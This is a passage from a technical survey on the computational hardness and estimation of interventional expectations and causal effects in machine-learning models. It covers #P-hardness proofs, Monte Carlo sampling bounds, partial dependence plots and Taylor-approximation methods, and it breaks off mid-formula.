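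Interventional expectations are no longer hard to compute when they are taken over a dataset, since averaging over its N rows, as a partial dependence plot does, takes only N model evaluations. The counting proof relies on a distribution that spreads its weight over exponentially many inputs, while a dataset of 10,000 rows gives weight to at most 10,000. However, the average then describes the dataset rather than the population. If a formula has one satisfying assignment in 2^60 and no row contains it, the dataset average is exactly 0, although the population average is not.

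### Dividing by a learned probability

The same obstacle appears when an analyst estimates a treatment effect and has no model f to run. She can instead learn the joint distribution of treatment x, outcome y and covariates z from data, and apply the back-door formula to the learned distribution:

Σ_z P(z) P(x, y, z) / P(x, z)

*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) studies how hard it is to compute exact causal effects with probabilistic circuits. These are arithmetic circuits that represent a probability distribution and are structured to make long sums easy to compute. The usual shortcut is to factor a sum of products. If a function of 60 binary variables is a product of 60 one-variable factors, its sum over all 2^60 combinations equals a product of 60 two-term sums. A decomposable circuit multiplies only parts that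 share no variables, so a computer can sum out any set of variables in one pass through the circuit.

Division disrupts this, because the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals. For example, 1/(2 + 3) is 0.2, while 1/2 + 1/3 is 0.83. A further restriction, determinism, avoids the problem by requiring that at most one branch entering each addition is non-zero for any complete input. The reciprocal of the sum is then the reciprocal of that branch.

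To get P(x, z), however, the analyst has to sum out y. Two branches that were never non-zero together may have differed only in the value of y. Once y is summed out, both can be non-zero for the same x and z, and the reciprocal of their sum does not split into separate reciprocals. Wang and Kwiatkowska's Theorem 4 states that the back-door sum is #P-hard even if the circuit is deterministic and structured decomposable, which means that all its multiplications divide the variables according to a single tree.

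Their proof builds a circuit in which, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, P(x, y, z) is 1 for every z when y has the value of interest. When y has its other value, the probability is e^(−t), where t is a weighted sum of the covariates plus a constant. Both parts are products of one-variable factors and easy to sum. But P(x, z) is 1 + e^(−t), and its reciprocal is the logistic function σ(t). For m binary covariates, the back-door sum comes to

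2^m + 2 Σ_z σ(t)

and so contains the average output of a logistic regression, which Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved #P-hard to compute. The limit on precision is the same here, since the proof inherits its hardness from theirs.

The causal effect equals this sum wherever a back-door adjustment is valid, so any exact method for the effect would also compute the sum, however clever its formula. Wang and Kwiatkowska do show that the problem becomes tractable again under a stricter kind of determinism, defined by x and z alone.

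### Satisfiability for causal statements

Separate research on causal models in general includes the problem of deciding whether any structural causal model makes a given set of statements about probabilities all true. One such statement is "the recovery rate if everyone took the drug would exceed 0.7". The statements may concern observed frequencies, interventions or counterfactuals, which are, in order, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

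*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) completes a classification of these problems that earlier authors began. The table lists how hard the problem is at each level of the hierarchy, depending on which operations the statements may use. The symbol Σ denotes a summation operator, which lets a short statement express a sum over all the values of some variables.

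| Operations allowed | Observed frequencies | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition, multiplication and Σ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

The classes are believed to get harder in the order NP, NP^PP, PSPACE, NEXP, succ-∃ℝ. NP^PP is roughly NP for a computer that can count solutions in a single step. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory, and NEXP covers problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Succ-∃ℝ covers deciding whether an exponentially large system of polynomial equations, given by a short description, has a real solution.

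Without Σ, causal questions are no harder than plain logic, even at the counterfactual level. But a statement about an average over m binary variables must then list all 2^m terms, so a bound that is polynomial in the length of the statement is still exponential in m. With Σ, the statement is short, and the problem is harder relative to its length. If only addition is allowed alongside Σ, the difficulty also increases at each level of the hierarchy. If multiplication is allowed too, counterfactual questions are no harder than questions about observed frequencies. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (2024) reaches this last result independently by the same argument.

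Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander (2025), in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, explain that any satisfiable set of statements written without the summation operator (Σ) has a small model, in which only polynomially many combinations of values have a non-zero probability. With Σ, a small model is no longer guaranteed. They also study the case in which the analyst already knows the causal graph. This knowledge never makes the problem easier, because the complete graph, with an arrow between every pair of variables, places no restriction on the models. For interventions with addition and Σ, knowing the graph raises the difficulty from PSPACE to NEXP.

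These theorems are only indirect evidence about how hard it is to explain a model. They concern the search for some causal model that fits a set of statements, whereas someone computing an ACE already has the model and needs to evaluate one quantity in it. They do support the view that averaging over many variables is the hard part, since interventions don't make the problem harder until the language can express such averages compactly.

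### Worst cases and trained models

A #P-hardness proof shows that every polynomial-time method fails on some models, unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time, but those models may not include the networks people train. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables from chip design checks, because solvers can exploit the formulas' structure. Similarly, standard exact methods for causal inference take time exponential in the treewidth of the graph, a measure of how densely connected it is, but Darwiche reports that compiled circuits have made inference practical for some models with a treewidth in the hundreds.

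Exact effects could be easier to compute for a trained network than in the worst case, because the network might ignore most of its inputs or respond to them almost linearly over the relevant range. But no theorem shows that trained networks are easy in general, so anyone who wants to compute an exact answer efficiently has to find the property that makes a particular network easy. Hardness proofs describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs, so direct summation remains practical for models with few inputs.

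Worst cases matter more when the person who builds the model has something to hide. Suppose a lender's network ignores x1 unless the other inputs match a secret 128-bit password, which the network stores only in scrambled form, as a login system does. The ACE of x1 is at most 2^−128, so an estimate with ordinary additive error cannot distinguish it from zero. Reading the weights does not reveal the password either, if the scrambling is secure. An auditor who wants to know whether x1 can ever change a decision must determine whether its effect is exactly zero, and the hardness results apply in full to that question.

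## The view that sampling removes the problem

Random sampling of inputs (the Monte Carlo method) can estimate an interventional expectation to within a small additive error, and the sample does not need to grow with the number of features. The hardness proofs do not rule this out because they concern exact answers, relative error and exponentially small additive error.

### The algorithm and its error bound

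The analyst needs a model she can run and some background data, meaning real inputs that supply the values of the features she does not set. To estimate E[f | do(x1 = 1)], she follows four steps:

1. Draw N rows at random from the background data.
2. Overwrite x1 with 1 in every row and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on each of the N altered rows.
4. Average the N outputs.

Drawing whole rows preserves any correlations between the other features. In the three-feature example, x2 or x3 is 1 in 60% of rows, so each output is 1 with probability 0.6 and the average approaches 0.60 as the sample grows.

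For outputs between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the average is likely to stray. Let D be the amount by which the sum of the N outputs exceeds its expected value. The estimate is too high by e or more when D ≥ Ne, or equivalently, for any t > 0, when exp(tD) ≥ exp(tNe). A positive quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so the chance of this is at most E[exp(tD)] / exp(tNe). Because the rows are independent, the numerator is a product of N factors, one per row, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most exp(t²/8). The resulting bound, exp(Nt²/8 − tNe), is smallest at t = 4e, where it equals exp(−2Ne²). Estimates that are too low have the same bound, so the total chance of an error of e or more is at most 2exp(−2Ne²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d gives

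N = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, e is 0.01 and d is 0.05, and the formula gives 18,445 model evaluations. The formula does not include the number of features n, so a model with 20 inputs needs the same sample size as one with 20,000. For the black-and-white image with 784 pixels, 18,445 evaluations replace 2^783. The derivation requires the rows to be independent, but the features within a row can depend on each other in any way.

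Increasing accuracy requires many more additional evaluations than increasing confidence. Reducing the error to 0.001 multiplies the sample by 100, to about 1.84 million evaluations. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.01% takes 49,518 evaluations, less than three times the original sample.

Hoeffding's bound allows for the most spread-out outputs possible, half of them 0 and half 1. Most models' outputs vary less. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 384 rows are enough to put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth 95% of the time, using the normal approximation. The analyst can usually estimate the standard deviation from the outputs already collected and stop when the error is small enough.

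### Sampling and grids

The error of a random sample shrinks as N^(−1/2), while the error of the second-order grid shrinks as N^(−2/m). The two rates are equal when m is 4, and the grid's error shrinks faster only with fewer features. Constants also matter, so at a fixed accuracy the grid can still need fewer evaluations with slightly more than four features. For smooth functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the setting of the lower bounds by Hinrichs and colleagues, the range is twice as wide and Hoeffding's formula gives 73,778 evaluations for an error of 0.01. The midpoint grid guarantees the same accuracy with 15,625 evaluations for six features, but needs 279,936 for seven.

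With 100 features, the same 73,778 random evaluations achieve, with 95% confidence, an accuracy that any deterministic method needs at least 1.5 × 10^79 evaluations to guarantee. The lower bound does not apply to random sampling because it depends on a fooling function that is zero wherever the algorithm evaluates f, and nobody can build one before the points are drawn at random. Although every sample is misleading for some functions, at most 5% of samples are misleading by more than 0.01 for any given function.

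### Two published costs for the same average

Two papers that share an author differ widely on how much computation it takes to evaluate an interventional expectation directly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe one pass through the network per training row for each value the analyst wants to set, so the computation grows linearly with the size of the dataset. Reddy and colleagues describe computation that grows exponentially with the number of features averaged over.

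The two figures differ because Reddy and colleagues count every combination of feature values, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues count only the combinations in the training data. If the analyst treats the frequencies in the dataset as the true distribution, the average over its rows is the exact interventional expectation. With 10,000 rows and ten values to set the feature to, computing this takes 100,000 model evaluations.

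Repeated rows reduce the number of evaluations further, since the model has to run only once on each distinct combination of the remaining features. An exact calculation for one value therefore takes at most N or k^m model evaluations, whichever is smaller. For Reddy and colleagues' lung cancer dataset, 64 evaluations are enough however many patients it contains. In a dataset with hundreds of features, k^m is far larger than N, so N is the limit.

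If the analyst instead wants the average over the population the rows came from, the same computation gives an estimate with a sampling error. Loftus and colleagues take this view when they call an average over their explanatory dataset a Monte Carlo estimate. For 10,000 rows, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error below about 0.014 with 95% confidence. This bound is guaranteed only if the rows were not used to train the model, because a model may behave differently on its training data than on new rows.

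### Whether dimension raises the variance

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject the sampling estimate. They write that it is unbiased but has high variance "due to the curse of dimensionality", and that a pass through the whole training set for each query takes too long.

The first reason is wrong for most classifiers. The variance of the average of N independent outputs is

Var(f(s, Z)) / N

where Z stands for the m remaining features in a randomly drawn row. The number of features affects this only through the spread of f. If f is the average of m independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, its variance is 1/(4m), which falls as features are added. If f is 1 when an odd number of those features equal 1 and 0 otherwise, its variance is 1/4 for every m. No function with outputs between 0 and 1 has a variance above 1/4, so the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate)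 with 10,000 rows is at most 0.005 in any number of dimensions.

Sampling can still take exponentially many rows when the output has no fixed range. Suppose f is the product of m independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its average is 1, but its variance is 2^m − 1. With 20 features, the output is 1,048,576 in about one row in a million and 0 otherwise, so a standard error of 0.01 would take about 10 billion rows. A sample of 10,000 rows would almost certainly contain only zeros, so the analyst might not notice the problem. This cannot happen with classifiers that return probabilities, because their outputs lie between 0 and 1, although a rare output can still be hard to estimate with a small relative error.

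Chattopadhyay and colleagues used plain Monte Carlo in one experiment. They trained a generative network to produce images of handwritten digits from ten variables that select the digit and ten continuous variables that control its appearance. To find the effect of one continuous variable on each pixel, they fixed that variable and the digit, drew the other nine from a standard normal distribution, and averaged the network's outputs. They found that one variable controlled the digit's rotation and another its size. Nine variables are too few to test the claim about high dimensions, but a grid with ten points per variable would have taken a billion evaluations for each setting of the fixed variables.

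Their second reason is stronger, but an analyst with a large dataset does not need to process every row. A random subset of 18,445 rows is enough for an error of 0.01, whether the dataset has 100,000 rows or 100 million.

### Partial dependence plots

The best-known use of this average is the partial dependence plot, where the four steps above produce each point on the curve. Friedman designed the plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) to interpret models made of many decision trees, and noted that it works for any black-box model.

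He chose this average over averaging f only over the rows in which x1 already has the value of interest. If f is the sum of a function of x1 and a function of the other features, the partial dependence curve recovers the function of x1 up to an additive constant. If f is their product, the curve recovers the function of x1 up to a constant factor. The alternative average generally does neither, because it also includes the effects of features correlated with x1.

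Each point on the curve takes a pass over the data, which Friedman says "can be time-consuming for large data sets", so he suggests subsampling. One of his examples is a dataset of 13,317 garnets, with a model that predicts their titanium content from 11 other features. A curve with 50 points over all the rows would take 665,850 model evaluations, and a surface for two features, with 50 values each, would take 33 million. Such surfaces can be worth the computation. For the garnets, they show that gallium has little effect on the prediction when zirconium is at its lowest, and a growing effect as zirconium rises.

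For decision trees, Friedman gives a shortcut that does not use the data. The computer starts at the root of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the feature being set, it follows the matching branch. At a split on another feature, it follows both branches and divides the weight between them in proportion to the training rows that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

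The shortcut can disagree with the average over the data when features are correlated. For example, suppose a tree computes f = x1 AND x2 by splitting on x1 first, and in the training data each feature is 1 in half the rows and the two agree in 80% of rows. Among the rows with x1 = 1, 80% have x2 = 1, so the shortcut gives 0.8 when x1 is set to 1. But only half of all rows have x2 = 1, so the interventional expectation is 0.5. The two differ because the shortcut uses proportions from only the rows that reached the second split, which keeps the correlation that the intervention should remove.

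Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, and ask when the plot also shows an effect on the real outcome. They use housing data from 506 areas of Boston to study how air pollution affects prices. The causal reading requires that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime and distance from the centre, and that those features block every back-door path. They fit three kinds of model, and all three plots suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause missing from the data. Running the models on more inputs could not settle this, because it reduces only the sampling error.

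### Reducing the variance

The analyst can often estimate an ACE with far fewer evaluations by using the same rows for both interventional expectations. An input that gets a high score with x1 = 1 usually gets a high score with x1 = 0 as well, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the variation they share. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 whether x1 is 1 or 0. With separate samples, the two variances add up to 0.18, so a standard error of 0.005 takes 7,200 rows for each value. With the same rows and a correlation of 0.95 between the two outputs for a row, the variance of their difference is only 0.009, and 360 rows are enough. Partial dependence plots get this benefit automatically, since every point on the curve uses the same rows.

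Sharing rows makes the estimate worse if the two outputs tend to move in opposite directions. If f is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 half the time, the difference between the outputs is 1 for half the rows and −1 for the rest. Its variance is 1, compared with 0.5 for separate samples. To estimate an ACE to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the worst-case bound from Hoeffding's inequality requires 36,889 rows for each value if the samples are separate, and twice as many if they are shared. A small pilot sample will show which is better for a particular model.

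Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace the random points with points that an algorithm spreads evenly through the space, without the gaps and clusters of a random sample. For sufficiently well-behaved functions, the error is at most of order (ln N)^m / N. With two or three features, this is much better than N^(−1/2). But with ten features and a million points, (ln N)^m / N is about 250,000, too large to be useful for an output between 0 and 1. In practice, the error is often much smaller than this bound, particularly when the output depends mainly on a few features or on sums of functions of a few features each.

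It also requires a way to turn evenly spread points into realistic inputs. That is easy if the features are independent with known distributions, or if a generative model produces them from independent noise. An analyst with only a table of data can instead group similar rows and sample each group in proportion to its size, which removes the variance that comes from differences between the groups.

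### Estimating effects without running the model

All of these methods require running f on altered inputs. A regulator may have only a log of a lender's past applications and the scores the model gave them. She can still try to estimate a feature's effect by comparing applications that differ in that feature but are similar in the others, as in an observational medical study. Researchers have estimated causal attributions from recorded inputs and outputs for neural networks that classify handwritten digits and predict the severity of Parkinson's disease. This approach assumes nothing about how the model works, but it brings back the exponential dependence on the number of features.

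Choo, Squires and colleagues (2024), in *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set*, study how many records such an estimate needs. They assume that the analyst already knows a valid adjustment set of m variables with k values each, and wants an error of at most e with a failure probability of at most d. Let α be the smallest probability, in any of the k^m cells, that a record has the treatment value of interest. They prove that a number of records of order

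k^m/(eα) + 1/(e²α) + k^m/e²

is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The middle term resembles Hoeffding's formula and does not involve m. The other two grow exponentially with m, because the records have to reveal the average outcome in each cell separately. With 20 binary covariates, an error of 0.01 and α equal to 0.1, the total is about 10 billion records. An earlier lower bound, which Choo and colleagues cite, shows that no estimator can avoid a dependence on the number of cells that is at least linear.

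Someone who can run f needs only 18,445 evaluations for the same error, because she needs the data only to estimate how often each combination occurs, and a random sample is enough for that even if it doesn't cover every cell. The bounds of Choo and colleagues apply to outcomes with random noise. A model's output usually has no such noise, but even a noise-free log provides no information about the cells it does not contain.

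Choo and colleagues suggest looking for a smaller adjustment set. In their example, a treatment has many direct causes, but every back-door path also passes through one other variable, B. Adjusting for B alone is valid and, if all the variables are binary, reduces the number of cells to two.

Their algorithm first looks for a small subset of the covariates that makes the treatment almost independent of the rest. Dropping the others adds an error of at most the remaining dependence divided by α, a measure of overlap for the smaller set. The algorithm then uses the outcome data to look for a still smaller set. This works because testing whether variables are independent takes fewer records than learning their full distribution. The number of records needed for the first search grows with the square root of the number of cells. For 20 binary covariates, that is about 1,000 instead of 1,000,000,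 before the other factors. The number of records is therefore still exponential in m, but with half the exponent.

### The costs that remain

Sampling makes the number of evaluations for one interventional expectation independent of n, but each evaluation may be slow and expensive. If a call to a large model takes one second and costs one cent, 18,445 calls in sequence take about five hours and cost $184.

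An explanation usually involves many such averages. For an image with 784 binary pixels, estimating both interventional expectations for every pixel takes 1,568 averages, or about 29 million evaluations. The analyst can halve this by running the model once on each unaltered row, since every pixel already has one of its two values there. To be 95% confident that all 1,568 estimates are within 0.01 of their true values, she must divide the 5% chance of failure among them, which increases the sample from 18,445 rows to about 55,000. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

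The number of averages to compute grows exponentially again if the analyst sets many features jointly and tries every combination of their values. Three features with 50 values each have 125,000 combinations, each with its own average. Friedman recommends plots of one or two features, partly because people cannot read plots of more. Shapley values require an average for every coalition (subset of features), although an analyst can sample the coalitions too.

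The rows also have to come from the right distribution. Shuffling each column separately destroys the correlations between features, so the estimate can converge to the wrong value however many rows are drawn. Rows from one hospital can cause the same error if the question is about another hospital. A small dataset also limits accuracy because it cannot supply more independent rows than it contains. With 506 rows and an output between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.06.

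To estimate a total effect in the world's graph, the analyst needs a sample from the distribution after the intervention, which the original rows do not provide. In Loftus and colleagues' school example, she would have to set parental income and then draw a new funding level for each row from the equation that determines it. This requires a causal model of the features in addition to the predictor. Even in the model's own graph, overwriting a feature can produce inputs unlike any in the data, and a larger sample does not make them more realistic.

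## The view that the model should be approximated around the average input

Sampling treats the model as a black box and runs it thousands of times for each average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues considered this too slow, so they replace the model with the quadratic function that matches it most closely near the average input. The average of a quadratic has an exact formula that depends only on the means and covariances of the features. An analyst can compute these once from the training data, and their number grows only with the square of the number of features.

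### The second-order formula

Let μ be the input in which x1 has the value v that somebody sets and every other feature has its mean. For an input X near μ, Taylor's theorem gives

f(X) ≈ f(μ) + g · (X − μ) + ½ (X − μ)ᵀ H (X − μ)

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of f at μ, and H is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. Now average both sides over the other features. The deviations X − μ average to zero, so the middle term disappears. The product of two features' deviations averages to their covariance, which leaves

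E[f | do(x1 = v)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HΣ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The trace Tr(HΣ) multiplies each second derivative by the matching covariance and adds up the products.

Because x1 no longer varies, its variance and its covariances with the other features are zero in Σ. The other features keep their means and covariances from the training data, since setting one input of an ordinary network does not change the others.

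### Where the formula is exact and where it fails

The calculations in this subsection are illustrations, not published results. In the three-feature example, x2 OR x3 can be written as x2 + x3 − x2x3. With x1 set to 1 and both means at 0.5, f(μ) is 0.75. The second derivative with respect to x2 and x3 is −1, and their covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. This pair appears twice in the table, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−1) × 0.15 = −0.15, which brings the estimate to 0.60. This is exact because f is quadratic once x1 is fixed. Without the correction, the formula gives the same error as treating x2 and x3 as independent.

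With three features in the OR, f is no longer quadratic. Suppose the three are always identical and each is 1 with probability 0.2, so the true average of f is 0.2. The product form 1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x3)(1 − x4) gives f(μ) = 0.488 and a correction of −0.384, for an estimate of 0.104. The estimate is 0.096 too low because the formula leaves out the third-order term of the Taylor series. With ten identical features, the estimate is −0.32, although f is never negative.

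The formula also fails when inputs lie far from the mean. In the earlier logistic regression example, where t was equally likely to be 0 or 4, the correction moves the estimate from 0.88 to 0.72, close to the true 0.74. But if t is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the corrected estimate is 0.998 and the true average is 0.75. The logistic curve is almost flat at the mean, t = 10, so the correction is small even though the output falls to 0.5 at t = 0.

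In each case, the formula returns a single number with no estimate of its error. Unlike sampling error, the Taylor estimate's error does not shrink with more computation, and the simplest way to measure it would be to sample.

### ReLU networks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the formula for networks with smooth activation functions, but many networks use ReLUs. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of the input space and bends only at their boundaries. Its second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is just f(μ). If the network ends in a smooth function such as a sigmoid, the formula includes the curvature of that function but omits the bends in the hidden layers.

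The three-feature example shows how much this can matter. The small ReLU network

f = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3))

gives the same output as x1 AND (x2 OR x3) on all eight binary inputs, so its interventional expectation at x1 = 1 is also 0.60. At the mean, where x2 and x3 are both 0.5, it outputs 1. The Taylor estimate is therefore 1.00 for this network and 0.60 for the polynomial, although the two models agree on every input that can occur. The estimate depends on how a model behaves at fractional values that no real input has.

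The same problem arises whenever the average input is unlike any real one. The average of many handwritten digits is a grey blur, and the average loan applicant may have a value of 0.63 for a feature that is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. Training does little to determine a network's output on such inputs.

### Computing the correction quickly

Computing the whole Hessian takes about n backward passes, the computations that produce a network's derivatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by using the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without correlation. They multiply each eigenvector by the standard deviation along it to get a vector v. The trace Tr(HΣ) then equals the sum of the curvatures of f along these vectors, and each curvature takes three model evaluations:

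[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

with ε set to 10⁻⁶. In the three-feature example, there are two directions. When x2 and x3 rise together, the variance is 0.4 and the curvature is −0.4. When one rises as the other falls, the variance is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.1. The sum is −0.3, and half of it is the correction of −0.15 found above.

All the directions use the same evaluation at μ, so n directions take 2n + 1 evaluations, which a computer can run in three batches. For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the time per computation fell from 3.04 seconds with the full Hessian to 0.04 seconds.

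Chattopadhyay and colleagues also plot the second-order term from this shortcut against the exact one, and the points lie almost on a straight line. This confirms that the shortcut computes the Taylor correction accurately, but not that the Taylor estimate is close to the true average.

The shortcut's numerator is about 10⁻¹² times the curvature, which is far too small for single-precision arithmetic, the usual default in deep learning. ReLUs cause a second problem: if μ lies on a boundary between linear regions, the fraction becomes enormous. In the small ReLU network above, the shortcut gives a correction of about −447,000 for an average that must lie between 0 and 1. With real data, μ should rarely lie on such a boundary.

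The Taylor method takes 2n + 1 model evaluations, which is 1,569 for an MNIST image of 784 pixels. By Hoeffding's bound, sampling 1,569 rows instead keeps the error below 0.034 with 95% confidence, for any model with outputs between 0 and 1. With 10 features, the Taylor method takes only 21 evaluations, while the bound for 21 sampled rows is 0.30, which is nearly useless. The Taylor method therefore saves the most evaluations over sampling when there are few features and the model is smooth.

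### Causal regressors

Computing an ACE with the average baseline requires the interventional expectation over a feature's whole range. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the Taylor estimate at evenly spaced values and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. They choose its degree by Bayesian model selection, which penalises unnecessary complexity. Integrating the polynomial over the range gives the baseline, and evaluating it at any value gives the interventional expectation there without running the network again.

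The fit also has a predictive variance, and they suggest computing more points where it is high. This variance measures how well the polynomial fits the Taylor estimates, so it can be small even if those estimates are all wrong in the same direction.

They tested the regressors on a network that classifies irises into three species from four measurements. The curves show that small petals favour *setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*, which matches the petal-width thresholds in a decision tree trained on the same data. Because the network's hidden layers used ReLUs, the curves show little more than how its output changes when one measurement of an average flower changes. That was enough to find the right pattern in data that are easy to separate, but the experiment did not test the size of the effects.

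### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in its hidden state. If its outputs do not feed back into later inputs, the Taylor method works as before, with each input at each time step treated as a separate feature.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on sequences of 10 to 15 numbers in which only the first three indicate the class. It gave positive attributions to the first two and zero to the third, while integrated gradients gave positive attributions to all three. To check, they replaced one number at a time with noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none, so the network ignored the third.

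The sizes of the attributions agree less well with this check. The second number's attribution was 0.72 and the first's was 0.48, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. The two measures need not match, because an attribution measures the change in the average output and the check counts only changes of class. Still, the experiment supports the attribution of zero more than the other values.

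When a network's outputs become its later inputs, as in forecasting, setting one input changes the inputs that follow, so their means and covariances have to be estimated by simulation. For each value of interest, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the input to that value in every training sequence, run the network forward, compute the means and covariances of the simulated inputs, and apply the Taylor formula.

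This removes the method's advantage. By the paper's own count, the computation for one feature is proportional to the number of training sequences times the number of values, as it is for the direct averaging the method was meant to avoid. An analyst who has simulated all the sequences can average their outputs and does not need the formula.

One way to reduce the computation is to examine only the earlier time steps that still have a detectable influence on the output, according to the network's derivatives. For a network that predicts aircraft trajectories, this meant looking back about 20 seconds. The method was applied to a flight on which a slippery runway had prevented the pilot from braking in time. It found that the aircraft's acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds had strong effects on its sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. This agreed with the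 flight recorder's report, and a normal flight showed no such pattern. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only two flights, and there are no known true effects to check the estimates against.

### Storing the statistics in advance

Reddy and colleagues extend the Taylor method to networks in which some inputs affect others. They add connections among the inputs that follow a causal graph of the real features, and train those connections to predict each feature from its causes. In the income example, setting socioeconomic status also changes education and job role. The means and covariances therefore differ between interventions, and computing them takes up much of the method's running time.

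A technique called binning speeds this up. In an offline phase, it stores the means and covariances that result from the intervention for every training row, feature and value. To explain a new input, it finds the most similar training row and the closest stored value, and uses the statistics saved for them. To save memory, it can group similar rows and store the statistics only for the centre of each group.

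They also propose JᵀJ as a faster replacement for the Hessian, where J is the row of first derivatives of f. This requires computing only first derivatives. The table gives the run times in minutes on three flight simulator datasets, in which a recurrent network detects anomalies such as an incorrect flap setting.

| Method | Parking brake (48 features) | Flap (96 features) | Multiple anomalies (52 features) |
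|---|---|---|---|
| Full Taylor formula | 64.5 | 69.33 | 176 |
| Eigenvector shortcut | 20 | 41 | 91 |
| JᵀJ in place of the Hessian | 18.5 | 24 | 48.5 |
| Binning, full formula | 21.5 | 25.5 | 73 |
| Binning, eigenvector shortcut | 0.13 | 20 | 25 |
| Binning, JᵀJ | 0.004 | 1 | 3 |

The fastest combination reduces the time by a factor of about 16,000 on the parking brake data, but by factors of only 69 and 59 on the other two datasets. Reddy and colleagues do not say whether these times include the offline phase. The times probably exclude it, since 0.004 minutes is about a quarter of a second and the offline phase has to process thousands of training sequences.

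Replacing H with JᵀJ is hard to justify. The substitution comes from the Gauss-Newton method for minimising a sum of squared errors, where JᵀJ approximates the Hessian of half that sum when the errors are small. The Taylor formula needs the Hessian of the model's output, not of this sum. The units also differ. If the features have no units and the output is in dollars, H is in dollars and JᵀJ is in dollars squared.

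With this replacement, the correction becomes half the variance of the model's linear approximation, so it can never be negative. In the three-feature example, both first derivatives at the mean are 0.5. The correction is therefore ½ × 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30) = 0.10 instead of −0.15, and the estimate is 0.85 instead of 0.60. Omitting the correction would give 0.75, which is closer to the true value. For a linear model, f(μ) is exact, so the JᵀJ correction adds an error.

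### What the accuracy tests measured

Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy on their four smaller datasets by the root mean squared error against the true effects, averaged over the features. The table compares the Taylor method on an ordinary network and on one with connections among its inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary network | Connected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
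| Car fuel economy | 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 7 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Proteins in cells | 11 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The connections reduced the average error on every dataset, though their results on the lung cancer data varied widely (a reported spread of 0.33). The two columns come from differently trained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the error of the Taylor formula. An estimate can also be wrong because the network learned the wrong effect.

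Some of the errors are very large. For bronchitis in the lung cancer data, the error was 1.48 on the ordinary network and 1.11 with connected inputs. If the effects are differences between probabilities, they lie between −1 and 1, so guessing zero would never be wrong by more than 1.

Only the flight data have enough features to need an approximation, and Reddy and colleagues did not measure accuracy against the true average on those data. They plot the effects and note that, in many cases, the faster methods look similar to the "exact" one. But "exact" refers to the full Taylor formula, so the plots compare one approximation with another. The experiments therefore show that the method is fast with 48 to 96 features, but not that its answers are correct.

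### Passing means and covariances through the layers

Another family of methods also uses means and covariances but applies them one layer at a time. Each layer of a standard network first computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies an activation function to each sum. The means and covariances of the sums follow exactly from those of the inputs. For the activation function, the method assumes that each sum has a normal distribution. A ReLU then has a known average. If the sum has mean a and standard deviation s, it is

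a Φ(a/s) + s φ(a/s)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and φ is its density. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.40. The Taylor formula gives 0, because it examines the ReLU only at the mean, whereas this calculation takes the whole spread into account.

On the small ReLU network above, the layer-by-layer calculation gives 0.67, compared with a true value of 0.60 and a Taylor estimate of 1.00. Two binary features are a hard case, because their sum is far from normal. Sums of many weakly related features are usually closer to normal.

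The method also has to track how the activations vary together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace this work back to formulas for means and variances that Frey and Hinton published in 1999. Gast and Roth (2018) applied means and variances to modern networks but ignored covariances between neurons, which Wright and colleagues (2024) added. For two normal inputs with covariance c, the covariance after the activation function is

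d1 e1 c + d2 e2 c²/2 + d3 e3 c³/6 + ...

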